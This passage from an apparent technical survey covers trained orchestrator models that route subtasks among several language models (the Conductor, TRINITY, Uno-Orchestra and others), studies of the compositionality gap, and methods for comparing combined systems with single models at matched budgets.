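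### Choosing workers or writing subtasks

With full budgets, GPT-5 did best on AIME25 and Gemini did best on the other two benchmarks. A user who picked the best worker for each benchmark would average 71.0%, less than 2 points below the Conductor. More than half of the Conductor's 4.3-point lead could therefore come from choosing the right model for each benchmark, without dividing any tasks. Under restricted budgets, the same user would average 52.6%, over 9 points below the Conductor, so the workflows contributed far more there.

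Nielsen and colleagues also replaced parts of the system. The table combines their results with full budgets. The third column is the average over AIME25, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond.

| Orchestrator | Workers | Average | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Conductor | GPT-5 in every step | 69.8 | – |
| GPT-5, prompted | All seven | 63.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted | The three strongest | 70.9 | 67.4 |
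| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | The three strongest | 72.0 | 70.3 |
| Conductor | All seven | 72.9 | 83.9 |

When GPT-5 carried out every step of the Conductor's plans, the Conductor's lead over GPT-5 alone fell from 4.3 points to 1.2, so most of the benefit with full budgets depended on using different models as workers.

When prompted to direct all seven workers, without training, GPT-5 did worse than it did alone. It gave weak models important jobs, such as the final check, and they often broke the required answer format. Gemini, prompted to direct only the three strongest workers, came within a point of the Conductor on the three new benchmarks. The large difference was on LiveCodeBench, where the Conductor had trained on older problems and Gemini had not learned that Claude was a weak choice. Training seems to have taught the Conductor mostly about its workers, which helped most on familiar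 kinds of task. An evaluator with no budget for training could get close to the Conductor's results on new tasks by prompting a strong model and removing the weak workers.

Well-written subtasks mattered mainly for programming. Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor so that it still chose the workers and access lists but gave every worker the same instruction, to solve the user's question. Under restricted budgets, this lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 64.3% to 58.6%, but lowered scores on the other three training-related benchmarks by less than a point. They explain that programming problems have many constraints and format rules, while the other questions are usually a few sentences long, so a worker can do well when simply asked to solve them.

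A weak worker can still be useful in a narrow role. In one BigCodeBench task, GPT-5 kept adding information to a chart's title, although the task prescribed the exact wording. A plan that ended with a format check by Qwen3-32B solved the problem.

### Smaller orchestrators, other workers and second attempts

Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Conductor in the same way. By the end of training, both sizes chose the same three strong workers about equally often, but the larger one scored higher on LiveCodeBench because it wrote better subtasks. In one mathematics problem, the user asked for the final value without any explanation. The 3-billion-parameter model passed this request to the first worker, even though two later workers needed to see the steps to check the solution. Apparently, a very small model can learn to choose workers, but writing instructions that help the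 next worker takes more ability.

An orchestrator that has learned the strengths of seven particular workers may do badly when the pool changes. To prevent this, the researchers briefly trained the Conductor further, giving it a random subset of the workers for each question. The adapted version did as well as before when it had only the three commercial models. With only the open models, which it had rarely used before, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under restricted budgets. Claude had no reasoning tokens in that test, so the result does not show that the open models together would beat Claude at full strength. An evaluator who wants to add a newly released worker would need to train the Conductor again, because random subsets prepare it only for combinations of workers it already knows.

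A third version, the recursive Conductor, can read the final answer from its first plan, then either accept it by returning three empty lists or write a new plan to check or correct it. Under restricted budgets, recursion raised the average score from 61.9% to 63.0%. The BigCodeBench score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, about three more tasks solved, while the AIME25 score did not change. On BigCodeBench, the Conductor responded to poor output from GPT-5 by giving more of the second-round work to Claude and Gemini. The gain required extra calls, though fewer than twice the original number, and it depends on the small model's judgement of an answer that a much stronger model wrote.

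### Writing a program for a whole benchmark

The Conductor writes a new plan for every question. *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write one workflow for an entire benchmark and improve it through testing. The workflow is a Python program that can call a single strong model any number of times. The small model can design the prompts, set the number of attempts and decide how the program combines the answers.

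The software runs each workflow on a set of validation questions with known answers. The small model then receives the accuracy and some examples of wrong answers, and writes a better version. It has ten rounds to do this. For MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, it arrived at a workflow with these steps:

1. The strong model translates the problem into English.
2. It writes several programs that calculate the answer.
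3. The software runs the programs and takes the most common result.
4. If this fails, the strong model solves the problem in the role of a mathematics expert.

In training, a workflow earned a reward of 1 if it beat all earlier versions, 0.5 if it beat only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Running workflows is slow, so Nie and colleagues first recorded a few hundred attempts and then trained the model on the records, giving more weight to attempts with higher rewards. This took about one hour of GPU time.

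With GPT-4o-mini as the strong model, the best workflow scored 76.6% on GSM Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The best earlier automated method, in which GPT-4o designed the workflows, reached 52.5%. Without the reinforcement learning, the new framework scored 60.6%, so both the framework and the training contributed. The gains were smaller on benchmarks outside the training set, with scores of 45.9% against 42.0% on GPQA and 95.4% against 92.1% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Overall, Nie and colleagues report improvements of 2.9 to 24.6 points over the strongest automated method.

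This procedure automates part of capability elicitation, but it requires labelled questions that are separate from the test. The main experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which were behind the best models in 2025. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this and expect new difficulties as the gap between the small model and the strong one widens.

### Choosing a worker without writing anything

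The orchestrator in *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does even less. It is a model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the question and the conversation so far. A small added layer then uses its internal activity to choose which model to call next and which role to give it. The roles are thinker (suggest a plan), worker (carry out a step) and verifier (check the solution). Each role has a fixed prompt, and the orchestrator writes no instructions of its own. The process stops when a verifier accepts the solution or after five turns.

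Training adjusted fewer than 20,000 numbers, most of them in the added layer. Xu and colleagues used an *evolution strategy* instead of reinforcement learning. It tests a few dozen slightly different versions of these numbers and moves towards an average of the best. With similar budgets, the evolution strategy reached 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, while REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, reached 25.3%. REINFORCE struggled because each number has only a tiny effect on whether the final answer is right, which is hard to detect when the reward varies randomly. The Conductor had less of this problem, probably because it started as a model that could already write sensible plans.

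TRINITY and the Conductor both came from Sakana AI and used the same seven workers. Sakana later built its Fugu orchestrators on the two systems. Under restricted budgets, TRINITY averaged 54.2% on AIME25, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, 1.9 points above the best single worker. The Conductor's lead over the best single worker was 9.6 points. With full budgets, TRINITY scored higher on LiveCodeBench, with 86.2% against the Conductor's 83.9%. But GPT-5 alone also scored slightly higher in the TRINITY tests than in the Conductor tests (83.8% against 82.9%), so the two results may not be exactly comparable.

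Xu and colleagues also report the *oracle union*, the share of questions that at least one of the seven models answers correctly alone, which is the upper limit for routing. TRINITY came close to this limit on three of four benchmarks. Good selection could explain most of its success on those three, and we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the workers together solved problems that none could solve alone. But selection was not the only factor, because removing the three roles lowered the average over the four benchmarks from 70.4% to 67.0%.

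### Learning to divide under a cost limit

The Conductor's reward did not include price. Shao, Lin and colleagues (*Route-and-Reason*, 2025) aimed to use expensive models only for subtasks that need them. Their system, R2-Reasoner, has two trained models. One divides the task into subtasks, and the other assigns each subtask to a model from a pool that ranges from small local models to large commercial ones.

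The two models first learn from examples. For the first model, Shao and colleagues generated several divisions of each task and kept one that led to a correct answer, preferring few subtasks, short solutions and a logical order. For the second, they searched for cheap assignments that still worked. The search started with small models for easy subtasks and large ones for hard subtasks, then tried smaller models if the final answer was right and larger ones if it was wrong. They then used GRPO to train the two models in turns, keeping one fixed while updating the other. Across four benchmarks, they report that the cost of commercial calls fell by 86.85% while average accuracy rose by 1.23%. For an evaluator, such a system is mainly useful for making large test runs affordable, because an evaluator looking for the best possible performance has no reason to avoid the expensive models.

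Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, put both decisions into one 7-billion-parameter model. At each turn, it either answers directly or divides the task. If it divides, it gives each subtask a worker and a type of action, such as step-by-step reasoning, a search or running code. It then sees the results and can change the plan, which the basic Conductor cannot do. The model first imitated 61,201 successful runs by a stronger orchestrator, and then practised with reinforcement learning on questions that the stronger one had failed. The reward for a complete run is

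$$R = b\,[(1-\alpha) + \alpha(1-\hat{c})] + (1-b)\,S$$

where b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ĉ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is a small bonus of at most 0.1 for a well-formed plan. With α set to 0.1, a correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so the model cannot profit from cheap wrong answers. The cost still matters, because the training method rescales the rewards within each group. If every attempt at a question is correct, the cost is the only thing that separates them.

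Cui and colleagues also addressed the problem of giving a whole plan a single reward. They calculate a separate advantage for each turn by comparing it with similar turns in other attempts at the same question. This raised average accuracy only from 76.0% to 77.0% over the previous version of their training, but it cut the cost per question from 17 cents to 10 cents.

Uno-Orchestra also provides part of the missing test on GAIA, the benchmark on which small untrained planners had done poorly. With the same workers, the untrained 7-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 50.5% and the fully trained one scored 82.0%. Training can therefore make a small model much better at directing others, even when the task needs searches and changes of plan. A 4-billion-parameter version nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter one after the imitation stage but gained less from reinforcement learning, especially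 on tasks that use tools.

Across 13 benchmarks, Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% at about $0.10 per question. AgentOrchestra, the best of 22 competing systems, averaged 66.2% at $1.21. Cui and colleagues' main comparison does not test any worker model alone, although the pool included models as strong as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Uno-Orchestra scored 66.5% on AIME problems and 44.0% on LiveCodeBench, whereas the older GPT-5 alone scored 90.8% and 82.9% with full budgets in the Conductor study. The problem sets and token limits differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the strongest worker with a generous budget might have beaten the whole system on some of these benchmarks.

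## Combining the answers in context

Once the solvers have replied, the composer must work out what each answer refers to and where it belongs in the solution. A model can fail at this even when it has the evidence it needs. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) reports that on questions requiring facts from several sources, even DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes gave reasoning that had the right number of steps but was only partly correct.

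### Partial results and solved examples

A stronger model can answer parts of the actual problem, and the composer then inserts these answers into its solution. Alternatively, the stronger model can solve a similar problem in full, and the composer imitates the method.

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of calculating ((5 + 4) × 100 + 267) / (3 × 10). One subquestion asks for the numerator, which is 1,167, and another asks for the denominator, which is 30. The composer only has to divide 1,167 by 30 to get 38.9, but it needs to be given which number is the numerator, because the two answers alone don't provide that information.

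Suppose one pipe fills a tank in 6 hours, another fills it in 3 hours, and the question is how long both take together. The stronger model, which is not given this problem, writes a solved example about pipes that take 4 and 12 hours. Those pipes fill 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 of the tank per hour, so together they need 3 hours. The composer applies the same method to the original problem, where the pipes fill 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 of the tank per hour, and gets 2 hours.

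Wrong partial results do harm, but even a correct solved example can mislead. If the second pipe empties the tank in 12 hours, the composer has to subtract its rate (1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12), so filling takes 12 hours. A composer that copies the addition from the example gets 4 hours.

### The compositionality gap

A model may know every part of an answer and still fail to put the parts together. In 2022, Ofir Press and co-authors named this the *compositionality gap* and measured it on GPT-3 models, with questions that each combined two facts. The gap is the share of composite questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every subquestion correctly:

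$$\text{gap} = \frac{N(\text{all subquestions right, composite question wrong})}{N(\text{all subquestions right})}$$

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 composite questions, each with two subquestions. It answers both subquestions correctly for 60 of them, and it also answers 45 of those 60 composite questions correctly. It misses the other 15, so the gap is 15/60, or 25%.

Evaluators should check the denominator in any published figure, because dividing by all 100 questions would give 15%. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap differently, as the drop in accuracy from single questions to composite ones. Suppose the model gets one of the two subquestions right in each of the other 40 cases, but none of those composite questions. Its accuracy is then 80% on subquestions and 45% on composite questions, a drop of 35 points.

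The gap also suggests what kind of help a model needs. In the 15 cases where it gets both parts right, single-model decomposition, in which the model writes down its own intermediate answers, may be enough. In the other 40, it gets at least one part wrong, so a stronger solver would help more.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures the gap on newer models. In one task, the model is given a park and must name the capital of the country it is in, so the correct answer for "Mount Rainier National Park" is "Washington, D.C." In another, the model adds 100 to a number and doubles the result. The table covers four such tasks with 100 examples each.

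| Model | Compositionality gap (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 49 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31 |

Larger models did better, but the improvement levelled off, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version. The reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, had smaller gaps than the ordinary models of the same generation. OpenAI has not published enough about o4-mini to show that reasoning alone caused the difference. All of these models are now old. The prompts contained ten pairs of inputs and answers, whereas Press and co-authors had written out full questions, so the figures are not directly comparable with the original ones.

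A single correct answer to a subquestion may be luck, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Yu and colleagues therefore count a composite question only if the model correctly answers each subquestion and several rewordings of a question about each underlying fact. Their questions are about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had almost the same factual knowledge, yet they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combine two facts, though each figure is based on only about 20 questions. Longer chains were much harder, and with six facts every model failed at least two thirds of the questions.

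When Yu and colleagues let the models reason step by step, 70 to 75% of the failures disappeared. Using a single model that has to answer immediately as the baseline, as GPT-3.5 did in Wu and colleagues' single-stage test, therefore overstates the gain from composition.

### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

These tests mostly ask a model to recall facts and combine them, whereas a composer is given the partial answers in its prompt. The difference may matter. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites earlier research in which the failures with memorised facts did not occur when the facts were in the prompt. One explanation for those failures, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that a model often retrieves the intermediate fact internally but does not use it in later layers. Text in the prompt is available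 to every layer from the start.

Yu and colleagues found contrary evidence. They gave Qwen2.5-7B all the facts it needed about invented families, positions and numbers. It answered every subquestion correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and they report that it failed the composite question in 88.9% of those 36. Their results for the separate task types add up to 28 failures, or 77.8%. Both rates are high, but they come from one small model and very few questions. The prompt also contained raw facts, so the model had to work out the subanswers as well as combine them, while a composer that receives finished subanswers only has to combine them.

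### Learning to combine skills from examples

Solved examples add another difficulty because the composer has to work out which example applies to which step. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by assigning simple operations to symbols. An asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". The prompt never explains the symbols, so the model has to learn their meanings from examples like these.

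| What the line shows | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand |
| Swapping | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
| Both together | `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless |
| The question | `* Rich Humble #` | Proud Poor (to be found) |

The study covered nine such combinations, which also involved capital letters, past tenses and small sums. Liu and colleagues ran 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 2 to 30 examples of each single skill and up to 10 of the combined task, in random order. They averaged the results over four shuffles.

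More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the single skills usually made the models worse at it. The 13-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. The outputs show that this happened because the models often carried out only one of the two operations, and more examples of an operation made them more likely to choose it. The models matched the question to examples mostly by the symbols. When Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols in the combined examples with unrelated ones, adding single-skill examples made little difference.

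Showing the intermediate step in the combined example did not reliably help. For `* Rich Humble #`, such an example first gives "Poor Proud #" and then "Proud Poor". Given `* Grow Respect #`, a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as the first step, but then applied both operations again instead of only swapping the words, and answered "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps in every example, including the single-skill ones. The opposites example became "Step 1: * Dry Lie, Step 2: Wet Stand, Step 3: ???", and the swapping example had "???" at step 1. The labels show the model where each skill belongs in the sequence. The table gives average accuracy over the nine tasks with 30 examples of each skill but only two of the combined task.

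| Model | Plain examples (%) | With intermediate steps (%) | With labelled steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 13B | 56.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 30B | 67.6 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Llama 65B | 63.4 | 64.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.7 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
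| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |

Intermediate steps lowered the scores of five models, all older. They raised the scores of Llama 3.3 and the larger DeepSeek-distilled model by about 15 points, and adding the labels then gave Llama 3.3 no further gain. Stronger models may therefore need less help combining the steps. Liu and colleagues did not test frontier models or realistic tasks, so it is unclear how large the problem is today.

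Labeling each example only as "simple1", "simple2" or "composite" helped less. It raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 11.4 points in nine models, but extra single-skill examples still hurt performance. The model needs information about where a skill belongs in the sequence as well as which skill an example shows.

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for aligning examples with steps. Suppose a task has T steps and each step uses one of H possible skills. An idealised learner that sees only inputs and final answers can find the right combination, with an error of at most ε and a chance of failure of at most δ, from

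$$k = \frac{T\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. If it sees the intermediate results and knows which step each example belongs to, it needs only

$$k = \frac{\ln H + \ln(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples covering each step, where ε is now the smallest share of inputs on which two skills give different results. With 10 steps, 100 possible skills, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the numbers are about 490 and 99. Language models are not idealised learners, but the formulas explain why alignment should matter more as tasks get longer.

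Some combinations are easier than others. The tasks came from an earlier study by Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* In its main experiments, the prompts contained only single-skill examples before the combined question. Llama 2 70B got 97% right when each skill applied to a different part of the input, as in turning "684 cat" into "685 CAT", but 37% when both skills applied to the same words, as in turning "bell ford" into "FORD BELL". With examples of the combined task, it got 100% on both.

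An evaluator who has a strong model write examples for a weaker composer should therefore ask for complete solutions to similar problems, with the steps labelled, rather than separate demonstrations of each skill. If the composer still fails, the evaluator can check whether it followed the wrong example by comparing its wrong answers with the results of applying each skill alone.

### Merging answers that depend on one another

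Partial results are harder to combine when one subquestion needs the answer to another. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' method, RDD, handles this by giving every subproblem a name. One of their examples asks a model to replace each word in the list "Lucy, Abdou, Olivier" with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items. The model first writes two subproblems:

- **P-1:** Replace each word in the list with its length plus one.
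- **P-2:** Reverse the list {P-1}.

The braces mean that P-2 has to wait for P-1's answer. P-1 is still too complicated, so the model divides it again into three questions about word lengths and a fourth subproblem that adds one to each result. The lengths are 4, 5 and 7, so the answer to P-1 is 5, 6, 8. A scheduler, which is ordinary software, inserts this list into P-2, and the answer to P-2 is 8, 6, 5. The model then merges the results at the top level and returns 8, 6.

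Each merge prompt contains only the problem at that level of the tree, its subproblems and their answers, so it stays short however large the original task is. By comparison, the Conductor's access list controls which earlier answers a worker sees but does not insert them into the wording of the next subtask.

The merge prompt also includes an instruction to correct any mistakes. In one run, the first subproblem was to find the length of each word, but it left out the list of words. The solver returned a request for the list instead of an answer, and the second subproblem failed as well. At the final merge, the model still had the original problem, so it solved that directly without using either reply. The answer was correct, but dividing the problem had not helped produce it. An evaluator who counts every correct answer from such a system as successful composition will overestimate how well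 the parts work together.

Without such repairs, dividing a problem can only pay off if

$$\phi_d \times \phi_m > \phi_u$$

where φ_d is the probability of dividing the problem correctly, φ_m is the probability of merging correct subanswers correctly, and φ_u is the probability of solving the whole problem directly. If a model divides correctly 95% of the time and merges correctly 90% of the time, the product is 85.5%. A model that already solves more than 85.5% of the problems directly cannot gain, even with perfect subanswers. The subproblems must also each be easier than the original.

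Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues used Llama 3 70B in every role, so their experiments test decomposition with a single model. In one task, the model picks out a given letter from each word in a list and joins the letters. The prompts for this task used examples from other kinds of tasks.

| Words in the list | Subproblems solved correctly (%) | Merges done correctly (%) | Final answers correct (%) |
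|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| 10 | 93 | 99 | 85 |
| 20 | 92 | 96 | 71 |
| 50 | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| 70 | 93 | 85 | 28 |
| 90 | 90 | 81 | 11 |

The model divided the problem correctly every time, but errors in the many solving and merging steps added up. Merging became noticeably less reliable on the longest lists, even though it only involved joining short strings of letters. Dividing the problem did not help on shorter lists, but RDD began to outperform repeated chain-of-thought prompting somewhere between 10 and 20 words, and it used fewer tokens.

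With examples from the same task, 96% of merges were correct on lists of 70 words, and the share of correct final answers rose from 28% to 84%. Some of this improvement may come from a change in the prompting method used to solve the small problems. Still, examples of good merges take little effort to write, and an evaluator should include them before concluding that a composer is too weak.

### Checking each answer before it enters the prompt

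RDD leaves error correction to the merge. Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024), in *LM²*, try to catch errors earlier. LM², the successor to DaSLaM, adds a third model, the verifier, and proceeds one subquestion at a time:

1. The decomposer lists the concepts needed for the problem, such as a formula or theorem.
2. It writes one subquestion, and the solver answers it.
3. The verifier labels the answer as correct or names the type of mistake.
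4. If the solver misunderstood the question, used a wrong concept or procedure, or went wrong in the first step, the decomposer writes a new subquestion. Otherwise the answer goes into the prompt, and the decomposer uses it to write the next one.
5. At the end, the solver receives the problem, the concepts and all the subquestions with their answers, and writes the final answer.

By this rule, an ordinary calculation error after the first step can still enter the prompt.

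The solver is text-davinci-003, as in DaSLaM, and the decomposer and verifier are trained LLaMA-2 models with 13 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the decomposer earns a point when the verifier finds no mistake and loses between 0.05 and 0.2 points for each type of mistake, with the largest penalties for a misunderstood question or an error in the first step. The reward does not depend on the final answer, so the decomposer could in principle score well with easy subquestions that contribute little.

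| Test | Chain-of-thought (%) | DaSLaM (%) | LM² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 14.4 | 26.1 | 41.0 |
| Calculus | 14.0 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Algebra | 27.6 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 50.3 | 50.1 | 57.1 |
| JEEBench physics, multiple choice | 33.3 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| JEEBench chemistry, multiple choice | 40.0 | 14.6 | 53.3 |

The training data came from mathematics, so results in chemistry and medicine show how well the method transfers. DaSLaM's subquestions sharply lowered scores in chemistry, while LM² improved on chain-of-thought prompting. The verifier and the list of concepts both seem to matter. Without the verifier, the chemistry score fell from 53.3% to 30.0%, and without the list it fell to 16.6%.

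Coordination in LM² greatly improved an older model, but using a stronger model helped even more. GPT-4, working alone with the same structured prompt, beat LM² in 11 of the 12 JEEBench categories, including chemistry multiple choice, where it scored 66.6%.

### When the weak model has to compose

In LM², the strong solver sees the whole problem and writes the final answer. A user with confidential data may not want that. In *privacy-preserving delegation*, a small model on the user's computer asks a stronger remote model for help and combines the reply with private data that it never sends. PAPILLON is one such system, and Google published work in 2024 on getting help from other models without revealing private information.

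Suppose a manager wants to divide a $5,000 bonus between Ana, who worked 120 hours, and Ben, who worked 80, in proportion to their hours. The local model sends the remote model a query about how to divide a sum between two people in proportion to hours worked. The remote model returns the rule and a solved example, in which $900 is divided into $300 for 1 hour of work and $600 for 2 hours. The local model then calculates 5,000 × 120/200 = 3,000 for Ana and 5,000 × 80/200 = 2,000 for Ben. The remote model supplies the method without receiving the names, the hours or the size of the bonus.

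The local model has the harder role here. It must recognise which details are private, write a question that makes sense without them, and fit the reply to the real case. If it omits a relevant condition, the remote model cannot detect the omission. Suppose each employee must receive at least $2,200. If the local model leaves this out, the remote model's rule will be correct for the question it received, but Ben's $2,000 will be below the minimum.

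Replacing private details with invented ones is simpler, but it works only if the details do not affect the answer. In a letter, the local model can swap Ana's name for another and restore it afterwards. If it changes the hours, it has to redo the calculation when the reply arrives.

An evaluator needs separate scores for answer quality and for how much private information leaves the computer, because a system could get excellent answers by sending everything. Removing names and numbers is not always enough, since a question about "the bonus for the two engineers we hired in March" may identify them anyway. Two comparisons help interpret the quality score. The local model working alone shows whether the remote help made a difference, and the remote model with the full task shows how much the privacy restriction lowered quality. If the combination falls far short of the remote model, the evaluator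 can give the local model a well-written question and a correct reply, and if it still fails, the problem is in how it composes the final answer.

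## Choosing fair comparisons

A combination may score higher than a single model simply because it makes more calls. Composition gain excludes this explanation by giving both the same budget:

$$G(B) = S_C(B) - \max_i S_i(B)$$

S_C(B) is the combination's score with budget B, and S_i(B) is the best score that model i reaches alone with that budget. An evaluator can measure the gain in five steps:

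1. Fix the tasks and the scoring rule.
2. Fix the budget.
3. Run the controls, which are simpler arrangements that could explain a high score.
4. Run the combination.
5. Compare the combination with each control, task by task.

The controls come before the combination because an evaluator who already has a good score for the combination may put less effort into them.

### Fixing the tasks and the scoring

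All arrangements need to run on the same tasks, and the evaluator should tune prompts on separate ones. Running the combination only on tasks that both models failed saves money but biases the comparison in its favor. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single model would solve some of these tasks on a second attempt, and the evaluator would wrongly credit the combination with them.

The scoring rule can greatly change the result of a comparison. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 615 open-ended questions from business school cases. Each question had a checklist of points that a good answer covers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 88.4% of the points on average, but every point on only 49.6% of the questions. The gap between the best and the worst model was 6.8 percentage points with partial credit and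 17.6 when an answer had to cover every point. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the results can therefore make the gap look larger or smaller.

The grader needs checking too, because its errors may affect some systems more than others. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, tested a method in which copies of one model divide a programming problem among themselves. They found that LiveCodeBench's grader marked correct programs wrong if they read their input in a particular way, and that some answer keys accepted only one of several valid answers. With the original grader, the method raised GPT-5.6-Terra's score by 2.8 points, from 69.8% to 72.6%. With these errors corrected, the gain was 7.2 points, from 80.8% to 88.0%.

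### Fixing the budget

Two arrangements of models rarely use the same amount of every resource. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six to record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. The evaluator decides before the test which of these to match between the arrangements.

The combination and the control can use different amounts of the matched resource if the evaluator draws conclusions in only one direction. The evaluator can claim a gain only if the combination beats a control that used at least as much of the resource, and can rule out a gain if a control did as well with no more. If the control used less and scored lower, the comparison does not settle whether there was a gain.

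Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this rule to a 2025 study by Choi and co-authors, in which five copies of a model answered a question and then debated it. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate's answer was right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over the five answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The vote scored higher and used less computation than the debate, so the results rule out a gain from debating.

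Systems with the same token limit may use different numbers of tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a team the same limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens per question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent, and neither came close to the limit. Evaluators should therefore report both the limit and how much each system used.

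Researchers who compare systems at equal token budgets have to decide which tokens count. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalised a team for giving several agents the same instructions. Yang and Shi therefore matched the tokens that each system wrote, including hidden reasoning, and reported the rest separately.

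### What each control rules out

A composition gain has several rival explanations, and each control tests one of them.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Each model alone, in one attempt | One of the models can already do the tasks |
| Single-model decomposition | Dividing the task helps, even without a second model |
| The best single model with repeated attempts or self-revision, at matched budget | More attempts or more reasoning would help just as much |
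| Routing each task to the better model | The models are good at different tasks, and choosing between them is enough |
| The same final prompt, with the stronger model's answers removed or replaced by irrelevant text | The composer benefits from the prompt's format or another attempt, whatever the answers say |

Single-model decomposition can account for a large improvement. The method in *GVS5H* raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on 100 hard programming problems from 66.8% to 92.4% without using any other model. If Gao and colleagues had added a second model and compared the result only with a single call to Qwen3.8-27B, they could easily have credited the second model with the whole gain.

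The strength of the matched-budget control depends on how it uses its budget. Self-revision is often a poor use. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that revising an answer gave lower accuracy than ordinary step-by-step prompting, despite the extra computation. Voting usually works better, but it needs answers that can be compared automatically. For code or essays, the evaluator can call the same model again to read all the attempts and choose or write the final version. The evaluator should try several of these options on separate tasks and keep the best one as the control.

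An evaluator can calculate the oracle union, the upper limit for routing, without building a router:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max_i s_{i,t}$$

N is the number of tasks, and s_{i,t} is 1 if model i solves task t and 0 if it does not. A real router will usually score lower because it has to choose without knowing which answer is right.

Removing the stronger model's answers also shortens the prompt, so a useful second control replaces them with irrelevant text of the same length. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw a different part of the evidence for the right one. The copies were right 18.2% of the time when they debated, but only 1% of the time when they voted without debate, using nearly the same number of tokens. This looks like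 a 17-point gain from sharing evidence.

But when the copies received messages from unrelated questions instead, they did better still, at 24.8%, about the same as random guessing. Most copies initially chose the wrong candidate and kept that choice after reading real messages from others that had made the same mistake, whereas irrelevant messages led them to switch. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the version with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens, but the result gives no sign that the copies used one another's evidence. The model was right 92.5% of the time when a single prompt contained all the evidence.

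### A constructed example

Suppose an evaluator tests a weak and a strong model on 200 tasks and gets these invented results.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, one attempt | 40 | 20 |
| Strong model, one attempt | 110 | 55 |
| Either model, one attempt each (oracle union) | 118 | 59 |
| Strong model divides its own tasks | 120 | 60 |
| Strong model at matched budget | 124 | 62 |
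| Combination | 138 | 69 |

The combination beats the strong model's single attempt by 14 points. Its lead falls to 7 points when the strong model gets the same budget, so half of the apparent gain came from the larger budget. The remaining 7 points are the composition gain, provided the weak model does not outperform the strong one at that budget.

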